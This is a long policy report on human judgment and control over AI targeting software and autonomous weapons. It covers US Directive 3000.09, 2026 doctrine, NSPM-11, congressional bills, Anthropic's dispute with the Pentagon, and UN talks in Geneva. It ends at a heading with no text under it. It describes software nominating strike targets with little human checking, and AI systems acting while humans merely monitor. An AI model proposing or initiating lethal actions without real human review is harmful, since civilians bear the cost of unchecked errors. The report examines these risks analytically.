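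Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the mental judgement and the physical act. A reviewer who correctly judges that a building is a clinic but has no power to stop the strike has exercised judgement without control. Human Rights Watch also objects that the US policy does not define an "appropriate" level or say who decides it. In theory, a force could decide that very little judgement was appropriate. The policy also requires only that designers allow people to exercise judgement, so a commander who approves 12 launchers in 36 seconds might be using a system that meets this requirement.

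For software that only advises, "judgment" is arguably a better word than "control", because the commander still controls the physical act and is more likely to lose the chance to think. But "meaningful" is better than "appropriate" because it implies a minimum standard. "Meaningful human judgment" would combine the two, although a reviewer would still need the power to act on that judgment.

### Conditions that most definitions share

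Most of these definitions require someone to know what the target is and what surrounds it. That person, or someone else responsible for the system, must understand how the software works and when it fails, which takes testing and training. A human must make a real decision and be able to refuse. Someone must also answer for the result, including any faults that arose before the target list reached the commander.

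Of the four definitions that DiNapoli compares, only Horowitz and Scharre's does not require that a human be able to intervene after an attack begins. This difference matters less for software that only advises, because the commander can reject its advice before anyone fires.

Few of the definitions set a minimum time, but a commander needs time to meet the other conditions. Nobody can learn in 36 seconds what surrounds 12 launchers. A commander who approves strikes on them that quickly must already know, or must be relying on someone else who has checked and can still stop the strikes.

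## What do military rules require of commanders now?

These definitions bind a commander only once a government adopts them. The United States has adopted the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect that January. Since then, the Pentagon has rewritten its targeting doctrine, the president has ordered a new directive, and a Senate committee has proposed putting the standard into law.

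### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Most of the directive concerns the people who design, test and buy weapons. They must build each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate" and has no general rule that a human must approve each attack, so the Pentagon can field a weapon that selects its own targets if it passes the required checks.

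Commanders have fewer duties. Anyone who authorises, directs or operates one of these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The heads of the major US commands must also use each weapon in line with its design, testing and operator training. The rules set no minimum time for a decision and don't specify what evidence a commander must see.

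Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces use them in operations. Before the second approval, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures. They also check that trained operators can readily understand its controls, that engineers can quickly correct unintended behaviour, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A substantial change to its algorithms or intended targets can require a new review.

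The main exception to this senior review covers autonomous weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises the weapons and they fire only at objects, such as incoming missiles. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the review for other autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt too, because they are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected. An operator can select an individual target or a specific group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a certain model. By this definition, the commander who approved 12 launchers in 36 seconds probably selected 12 individual targets, even though software proposed them all.

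The directive allows a semi-autonomous weapon to identify potential targets and point them out, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. So the software may not have done the selecting, even though the directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement. The directive doesn't specify how much thought the operator's decision requires.

### Why advisory software falls outside it

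The directive covers software built into a weapon to identify targets for its operator, but it excludes systems that are not weapons. Maven is a program separate from any one weapon. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons with the related equipment, staff and services they need to be self-sufficient. A lawyer could stretch "related equipment" to include Maven, but a missile can fly to a set of coordinates whether a person or Maven chose them.

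If a missile steers itself towards a lorry, the directive requires engineers to test whether it might hit the wrong one. But it does not require anyone to test whether the separate software that identified the lorry as a missile launcher can tell a missile launcher from a drilling rig, even though an error in either system could kill the same people.

CSIS proposes to close the gap by treating the software that connects sensors to strikes as a weapon system in its own right. This would require a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons and matching changes to regulations, doctrine and training.

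The proposal might have less effect than it appears to. Because a human still approves the targets Maven nominates, the Pentagon could classify the software as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review. The directive's rules on realistic testing, operator training and understandable screens would still apply, and so would its requirement that the relevant staff can inspect data sources. Meeting that requirement could mean showing a reviewer that a database entry is six years old.

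The Pentagon could reasonably object that developers update this software often and that testing every change would delay useful corrections. It would also have to decide what counts as part of a weapon system, since ordinary maps and radios also help connect sensors to strikes. Tan (2026) agrees in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the current definitions cause problems, but argues for updating them rather than replacing them.

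Other, more general Pentagon rules do cover advisory software. The department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, require staff to understand the technology they use and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence authorisation law for 2026 also requires a standard method for assessing AI models the Pentagon uses.

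A 2021 memo added six tenets for responsible AI, including testing and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that project teams apply them unevenly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

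Ten projects out of more than 300 cannot show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage. But the staffing figures apply to the whole department. The office that helps teach the guidelines had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

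### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

US targeting doctrine affects Maven's users more directly than the directive does, because it sets out how staff and commanders should choose and attack targets. Commanders must follow joint doctrine unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The April 2026 edition is unpublished, and what the public knows of it comes from Bloomberg News, whose reporters reviewed the text.

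The new edition describes current practice as human in the loop, meaning that a human initiates actions. It then describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The passage is in a chapter on the future of targeting, so it does not by itself authorise commanders to work this way now. "Actions" could include sending a drone for a second look as well as opening fire, but the edition's reference to completely autonomous systems suggests that the passage is not only about camera drones.

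A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This can be consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing the present and the doctrine describes a possible future.

However, the official did not explain which decisions are critical. Approving a strike surely is, but labelling a lorry as a launcher may not be, even though the label can determine whether the lorry is attacked. The official also promised more than Directive 3000.09 requires. A commander who used an approved autonomous weapon would contradict the official's statement without breaking the directive. The Pentagon can also change its practice more easily than a published rule.

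Approving attacks and monitoring them differ most when staff are busy. Suppose software has mistaken the drilling rig for a launcher and the reviewer never gets to that nomination. With a human in the loop, nobody attacks the lorry because nobody has approved the attack. If the software can start the attack while a human monitors it, the attack goes ahead and kills the people queuing for water. A person monitoring 40 such attacks in an hour would have an average of 90 seconds to check each one and stop it if it was a mistake.

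The doctrine also warns the military against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix cautions that automation is no replacement for human thinking. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them. Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools their staff use.

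AI could help commanders check targets. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might catch errors, for example by comparing a proposed target with Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a human. Such a check might have saved the school in Minab, where commercial images had shown a playground for years. It would be less useful for a launcher that arrived an hour ago, because existing images wouldn't show it.

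### Has the Pentagon issued a new directive?

President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. Searches on 4 December 2026 found no record that the Pentagon had issued the update.

The Pentagon may have approved a replacement for the 2023 directive without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. But a secret directive would be hard to apply across the companies and test centres that have to follow it, so the 2023 version still seems to be in force, three months after the deadline for replacing it.

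NSPM-11 gives some idea of what the update could contain. It calls for faster adoption of AI and for systems that are reliable and "controllable", meaning that people can monitor and correct them. A system that acts while a human watches could meet that definition. The memorandum criticises foreign competitors for disregarding "appropriate human oversight", but it does not require the Pentagon to keep the directive's standard of human judgment. That omission doesn't repeal the standard, and the update could easily keep it.

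Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

The memorandum may have had a more immediate effect on advisory software, because it cancelled President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its accompanying guidance. That guidance set unusually specific rules for software that only advises. Agencies could not use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw it. They also could not issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without adequate warnings to readers. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems, also within 90 days. The new policy could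 restore these protections or leave them out.

The Pentagon has continued to expand its use of autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants it to begin operating by October 2027.

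### The Senate's defence bill

Congress could make the human-judgment standard harder to remove by putting it into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included the standard in its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would essentially ban using AI to apply lethal force without appropriate levels of human judgment.

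The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) explains how the committee tried to make that phrase more specific. Human operators would have to be able to supervise each system and stop it, with enough monitoring data to know when to do so. Systems would have to record the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy.

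Most of this language comes from a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Office of Senator Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) describes two risk levels, with more human oversight at the higher one, and applies them to AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons. The final law could therefore cover Maven, which Directive 3000.09 seems to leave out.

Some of the requirements suit weapons better than software that recommends targets, though. An operator who can stop a drone may save the people below it, but a commander using Maven can already refuse every target it nominates and lacks grounds for refusing the wrong ones. Records of the software's reasoning would be more useful, particularly if reviewers could read them before the strike as well as during an investigation.

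A memo about the Coons–Reed bill, reported in Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026), proposed human oversight and a manual override only until AI reached "a reliability threshold". This makes sense if the software is tested in the conditions where forces will use it. Otherwise, a classifier could pass the threshold in clear weather and then fail in snow, after the army had removed the people who might have noticed the failure.

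A separate bipartisan House bill goes further on targeting software. For its first five years, commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). But staff could have met this rule before the Minab strike by checking Maven's recommendation against the same outdated database, because people had made the entry. A useful rule would also require the second source to be recent and independent of the first.

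The Senate committee approved its defence bill by 18 votes to 9, but an attempt to bring it to the full Senate failed in July. The House passed its own version eight days later by 216 votes to 212. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the bills will expire if Congress does not agree on a final version before 3 January 2027. Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported after the Thanksgiving break that the committees' leaders were still negotiating. A search on 4 December found no final text.

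If the bill expires, its provisions on human judgment could soon return. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee that will write the next bill.

### Who sets the limits, the supplier or the state?

While Congress debated these rules, Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using its AI model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Axios reports that tensions grew after the military used AI in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and negotiations later broke down.

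Bloomberg News reports that Anthropic argued its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. A developer may know about weaknesses that its customers have not discovered. If Anthropic knows that its model generates false details when intelligence is incomplete, it has a good reason to prevent the model from being used for decisions nobody will check.

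Pentagon official Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to The Independent. Both sides appeared to want much the same limits, but they disagreed about whether a supplier should have the power to enforce them.

The Pentagon has a serious argument against giving a supplier that power. A company could interpret its terms differently from a commander and, in the middle of an operation, withdraw software that troops depend on. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive. But the argument assumes that the state has adequate rules of its own. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons and seems not to cover separate advisory software, so a contract may impose limits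 that no public rule does.

Anthropic's limits would not have solved the main problem with advisory software either. Under them, staff could have used Claude to summarise evidence and rank targets, and a commander could have approved the targets without checking them, because a human would still have made the final decision. A company also cannot easily see how the military uses its models on classified networks.

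After the talks failed, the government moved to cut Anthropic out of federal work and designated it a risk to the defence supply chain. In *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026), Coons's office called this an attempt to blacklist companies for requiring safeguards. Anthropic sued in March 2026. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it heard the case. These interim rulings concerned how the government had treated Anthropic, so they did not settle who may set limits on military AI.

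The president took the Pentagon's side of that question in NSPM-11. Agencies must now ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent agencies from using it. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A company can still decline to sell its software, but it would have little power to enforce conditions after the sale.

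NSPM-11 also bars suppliers from making significant changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help commanders, but only if someone tells them about the changes.

### How do other armed forces compare?

Other armed forces describe the human role in different words, and their rules differ even more in what they cover. The table leaves out the law of war, which binds all these countries whatever their policies on AI.

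| Force | Standard for the human role | Does it cover decision support? | Does it bind commanders? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Appropriate levels of human judgment | Only software that is part of a weapon | Yes, though officials can waive the senior review |
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets | Yes, through JSP 936, but that standard is for weapons | Yes, as ministry policy, not as an act of parliament |
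| NATO | Appropriate levels of judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | Yes | Not directly; members apply the principles through their own rules |
| Australia | Several layers of control, from design to the attack | Partly, through ordinary targeting procedures | The procedures do, but the paper describing them does not |
| Israel | Analysts must independently verify each target, according to the IDF | Yes | Yes, according to the IDF, but its directives are not public |
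| China | Weapons should remain under human control | Not specified | No, it is a diplomatic position |

JSP 936, a British Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI from November 2024, covers a gap in the US rules. It applies to AI throughout defence, so staff must assess the risks of a program like Maven even if it does not count as a weapon. Each major part of the ministry must also appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. But the British term "context-appropriate" is no more precise than the US term "appropriate", and a British commander could still receive more target nominations than anyone has time to check.

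Britain may be reconsidering its position. *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news item from 72news.ru, mentions in one line a Financial Times report that Britain might allow AI to choose targets in war. This is very thin evidence, and even if accurate, it describes only a possible change to the rules.

NATO's principles date from 2021 and apply to AI in general, including software that only advises. They matter more since NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025. Officers from different countries can work from the same target list but follow different national rules, so one may have to refuse a strike that another could approve.

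In a 2019 paper for United Nations talks, Australia described control as the combined result of design, legal review, training, rules of engagement and targeting procedures. This approach makes it harder to identify the minimum that the commander must still do personally.

Israel's rule, as the IDF describes it, is the most demanding of the six for advisory software, because it requires analysts to check every target themselves. It is also the hardest to compare with practice. If both the IDF's description and the Lavender officers' account are accurate, Israeli commanders did not enforce the rule.

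In a 2021 position paper addressed to other governments, China called for weapons to remain under human control. The paper does not specify what Chinese officers must check when software recommends a target, and their actual orders may be stricter or looser.

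## What have states agreed internationally?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons or with software that advises a commander. The closest agreement is a non-binding text on autonomous weapons that 128 states accepted in Geneva in September 2026. It calls for control and human judgment over these weapons, but states dropped several safeguards from it in the last hours of the talks. It also does not cover most targeting software.

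### How one state can block a rule

The 128 states are the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons likely to cause excessive suffering or to strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The Turkish broadcaster A News explains that the parties work by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal that many others support. The ability to block proposals gives military powers a reason to take part, but it also moves every text closer to what the most reluctant of them will accept.

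In 2023 the parties told a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" on autonomous weapons, but did not decide whether it would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who collected states' proposals in a draft called the rolling text. His account appears in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting held the following week.

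### What the text requires of people

The group officially adopted its report on 4 September, although the talks ran into the early hours of the next day. According to in den Bosch, the report requires control and human judgment to ensure that the use of autonomous weapons complies with the law of armed conflict. It also describes how people exercise that control and judgment and lists supporting measures.

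Italy's delegate added that people can exercise control "directly or indirectly". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, In den Bosch had earlier raised this possibility by asking whether judgement and control could come before the weapon selects a target. A commander who looks at a lorry on a screen and approves the attack exercises direct control. With indirect control, the commander might approve a drone's instructions in the morning and learn in the afternoon which lorry it hit.

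Word order may matter too. A few days before the adoption, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged states to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The American and Turkish delegates instead said "control and human judgment". Under that wording, a state could argue that a device such as an automatic boundary on a drone's flight counts as control.

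According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, Türkiye's delegate also said that these references set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control. Other states may read the text differently, but it would be hard to hold Türkiye to more than its own reading.

### What changed between the drafts

The fullest earlier version is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists two later drafts of the final report, dated 7 July and 3 September. The table compares some of their provisions with the adopted text.

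| Subject | December 2025 | Drafts of summer 2026 | Adopted text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law that applies | International law, especially the law of war | The same | Only the law of war |
| Ethics | Commanders give "due regard" to ethical considerations | A human can assess ethical considerations | Removed |
| Design and development | Covered | Covered | Removed |
| Changes to the weapon's mission | The weapon cannot make significant changes without a human | Only a human can make them | Missing, according to France |
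| "Predictable" and "reliable" | Neither word appears | Both required | Both removed |

The limit on changing the mission seems to have been removed from the text very late. Türkiye's delegate was still interpreting the paragraph containing it on the afternoon of 4 September, but a week later France listed the subject among those missing from the report. Without the limit, if a commander sends a drone to find missile launchers in one valley, the text has no specific safeguard against the drone switching to fuel lorries or moving on to the next valley.

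Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the other deletions, along with the removal of the words "explainability" and "traceability". The organisation campaigns for a treaty but still regarded the final text as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

### Did the United States and Russia remove a human check?

The Washington Post reported in late September that American and Russian diplomats had spent nearly 15 hours revising the document on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises the report, the two delegations removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", along with a provision requiring humans to review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the closed talks. Neither government responded to its questions.

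Other evidence supports the first claim. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph in the July draft that required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. On 3 September, Armenia's delegate welcomed the revised draft's safeguards on reliability, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. Human Rights Watch found that the final version no longer contained the words, so they must have been removed in the last day and a half.

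In den Bosch gave a possible reason in the same transcript. He said some delegations objected to terms in one paragraph, apparently this one, because they were not agreed terms in the law of war and states interpreted them differently. The legal concern is reasonable, although he had already added wording to explain the terms. Some of the substance survived, since he reported that the adopted text still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

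The evidence that a human check was deleted is weaker. The nearest provision in the December draft called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human", particularly about the effects of the weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. Human Rights Watch described a similar provision in the draft on 1 September. Neither version required a person to check each target, and the organisation's later list of deletions does not mention such a check. But Panama complained that practical guidance on applying human judgment and control had been left out, which fits the Post's account. The Post may have seen a later draft with a stricter clause, or described the broader provision in simpler terms.

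### What the clause would have changed for a commander

Suppose a commander sends an armed drone to search a valley for two hours and attack any missile launcher it finds. The drone mistakes a lorry with a drilling rig for a launcher. If the clause required a human to review each target, the drone would have to send back an image and wait. A reviewer might notice people queuing for water and call off the attack.

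This strict version would come close to banning autonomous attacks, because it would require a human to intervene and an attack is autonomous only if no human does. It would also stop the drone from attacking whenever jamming cut its link. A state that wants autonomous weapons because they work despite jamming would have a strong reason to oppose it.

A looser version would let the commander assess before launch whether it would be lawful to attack anything in the valley that matches the launcher profile. The commander might then shorten the search or exclude the area around a village, but nobody would look at this lorry before the drone hit it.

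The text is non-binding, so neither version would have bound the commander by itself. Removing the clause also leaves the existing legal duty to verify targets intact. But lawyers disagree about whether a person must verify them, and a clause accepted by all 128 states would have given strong political support to those who think a person must.

### Why most advisory software falls outside the text

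The December draft covered "a functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components" that can carry out the whole sequence from identifying a target to attacking it. People reportedly still made the decision to attack when using Maven and Lavender, so neither system would normally meet the definition, even if the person approving a strike barely looked at the evidence.

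In den Bosch read the definition broadly in one respect, recording before the adoption that it depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A Patriot battery with an auto-fire mode could therefore count as autonomous even while its crew used manual mode. If an army connected Maven to armed drones and allowed it to launch them without approval, the combined system could count too.

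He also explained an exception for a "specific group of targets" determined by the people planning or carrying out an attack. This exception resembles the rule for semi-autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The commander who approved 12 launchers without opening a file could claim to have determined such a group, but a critic could answer that approving a list without reading it does not count as determining the targets.

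The December draft called for understandable screens, training in what a system can and cannot do, and measures against automation bias. It applied these provisions only to autonomous weapons, though they would also suit advisory software well. People who review software's target nominations all day arguably need them more than the operator of a weapon that selects its own targets.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

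The CCW's parties met again in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). After talks lasting into the early hours of 21 November, the parties instead gave the expert group two more years to elaborate an instrument. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which could still be a binding protocol.

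Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", A News reported. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026, a goal they will miss by at least two years. The result is a small advance on the previous mandate, under which the group only had to formulate elements of an instrument.

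The United States argues that the law of war already governs these weapons. Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported in September that Washington preferred something closer to guidelines than to a treaty, and that it had formally asked at least six countries to support its position on the draft. At the preparatory meeting, the American delegate praised the work on human judgment but wanted more time to clarify how existing rules apply. He suggested a multi-year mandate, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. The November outcome is fairly close to his proposal.

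Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing The Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the November talks to prevent stricter limits. India also wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology.

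Austria, Brazil, Ireland, South Africa and many other states want to negotiate a treaty. Austria's delegate argued that without one, different national interpretations could undermine the law. Switzerland also favours a binding instrument but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that supported a treaty during the conference. In August, it had counted just over 70 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

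The American argument is strongest on the basic rules, since existing law already forbids attacks on civilians without a new treaty. It is weaker on human control, because states disagree about what existing law requires. If each state may decide for itself how much human judgment is enough, a treaty could at least set a minimum.

The Red Cross wants that minimum to include two rules missing from the July draft. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a serious risk to civilians and to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The other would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily. The bus may be a lawful target when an officer programs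 the weapon, but no longer be one when the weapon finds it back in ordinary service. An outdated database entry creates the same danger for a commander using advisory software, which the proposed rule would not cover.

### The vote of 163 states

In October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an international instrument. No state has a veto in the committee, so it can pass measures that a single state could block in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). But its resolutions do not oblige governments to negotiate.

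In 2023, 164 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*. That resolution only urged states to address the risks, so support has barely changed even though the request is now more demanding. Some of the 163 may still prefer an instrument that is not legally binding.

Stop Killer Robots has suggested that the General Assembly could launch treaty negotiations if the CCW remains blocked. States also went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and they might stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons too. South Africa wants a treaty but warned that moving the talks elsewhere would divide states further.

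### What declarations on military AI add

Political declarations cover advisory software more directly. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not Russia or China. It applies to military AI in general, so it covers a program that ranks targets as well as a drone that attacks them. Endorsing states undertake to test their systems rigorously and to train the people who use or approve those systems, so that they understand the systems' limits and the risk of automation bias is reduced.

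A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) has produced similar commitments. In The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action. In Seoul in 2024, a similar number, but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" that calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI. In A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the summit's declaration, but the United States and China did not.

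The governments that endorsed these documents chose to make political promises rather than accept legal obligations. No court can enforce the promises, and no inspector checks whether a headquarters has trained its reviewers. The wording is also loose enough to permit much of what worries critics. A commander who has taken a course on automation bias and then uses well-tested software to approve strikes on 12 launchers in 36 seconds may not have broken any specific commitment in the American declaration. To rule this out, a government would have to put a stricter requirement into its own orders, such as having someone examine a recent image of each site before the strike.

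## How can commanders stay in charge without giving up speed?

Many officials think a force at war does not have time for someone to examine a recent image of every site. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He wrote that military AI would be a race, "and therefore speed wins". Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his conclusion that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not behave as its users intend.

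### The argument from speed

Defenders of faster decisions argue that the side that gets through the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) first leaves its enemy responding to events that are already over. They say AI has shortened observing and orienting so much that the person checking each target is now the slowest part of the process. An enemy that cares less about civilians will drop this check, and a force that keeps it will lose ships, aircraft and soldiers to attacks it could have prevented.

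Even ARI, a US policy group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, agrees that the faster side has a structural advantage. It considers the case for autonomy strongest where jamming cuts the link between a weapon and its operator, because a weapon that must wait for approval is useless there.

Hegseth's remark about speed refers to how quickly the Pentagon develops and adopts AI. An army can adopt new software within weeks and still take an hour to approve a strike. Faster approval helps when a target is about to fire or leave, but much less when the wrong target has been chosen.

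In the earlier invented example, about 353 of 1,000 nominations were false. If a force fires one missile at every nomination, it uses 1,000 missiles to hit 647 lawful targets. If reviewers catch 80% of the false nominations and reject no lawful ones, the force hits the same 647 targets with 718 missiles. The review saves 282 missiles and spares the people they would have hit.

An enemy can also exploit haste. A force that attacks every decoy within two minutes is letting its enemy choose its targets. Raska warns that hostile forces can feed AI false information to distort its users' orientation, which is close to what Boyd wanted to do to enemy commanders.

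Raska's history of the loop describes a case where better judgement mattered more than better equipment. In Vietnam, the US radar-guided Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12% of the time. The US Navy set up its Top Gun programme in 1969 to give pilots realistic combat training, and Raska reports that their performance improved dramatically. Although other things also changed during the war, the pilots did not need a faster loop to improve.

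Human checking also may not be the slow step. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a US planning cycle for air sorties that takes 72 hours, so a ten-minute review adds little. But they want AI to shorten that cycle, and the speed argument against checking gets stronger as software removes other delays. In the earlier example, an analyst spent 120 minutes preparing a target and 10 checking it, so the check took 8% of the time. If software cuts preparation to 5 minutes, the check takes two-thirds of the time, and skipping it would let the analyst complete 144 targets in a shift instead of 48.

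Faster targeting increases output, but a force does not always need the increase. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, Küsters and Conradie (2026) argue that urgency did not rule out a review in the Minab strike or in the reported targeting errors in Gaza. They rely on press reports, and they go too far in treating it as nearly certain that Claude picked the school. Their point about urgency does not depend on that claim, because planners had prepared the first day's targets in advance.

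Nobody can be sure whether an enemy would stop checking its targets. The Pentagon's unpublished doctrine, as quoted by NDTV, says only that future speed and adversaries' AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. Even if an enemy stops checking, a commander has less time only where the enemy's speed threatens something. If the enemy bombs buildings without verifying them, the commander still has as much time to check a bridge before striking it, and is still bound by the law of war.

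### Seconds for missiles, hours for planned strikes

The argument from speed is strongest for defence against incoming missiles. In the 2003 Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado, the operator had less than ten seconds, according to ARI. A person cannot check much in that time, so most of the control has to come earlier, when a commander can decide which area the battery protects, what speeds and heights count as a threat, and when the crew may use automatic mode.

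ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. The rule would exempt defences that must respond faster, and commanders could waive it when a mission requires. ARI says people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven. These figures rest partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, which is weak evidence of how long people need to tell a drilling rig from a missile launcher.

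ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum that cannot guarantee real oversight, and it designed the rule for autonomous weapons, not for staff reviewing target nominations. Such a low minimum could do harm if applied to staff reviews, because a commander who spent six seconds reviewing a building could claim to have met the standard.

Planned strikes rarely involve such deadlines, and a headquarters can separate them from urgent ones. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 nominations are launchers that will soon fire or leave. Four reviewers can give each of those 3 minutes as it arrives, using 150 of their combined 2,880 minutes. In the remaining time, they can give 273 planned targets 10 minutes each and leave the other 677 for later shifts. Staff may be tempted to mark every target as urgent, so the commander should have to record what the force would lose by waiting.

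The software that produces a long list of possible targets can also free up time to check it. Admiral Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI can cut processes from hours or days to seconds, and that humans will always make the final decisions. If he is right about both, commanders can use some of the time saved to make those decisions.

### What to settle before an operation

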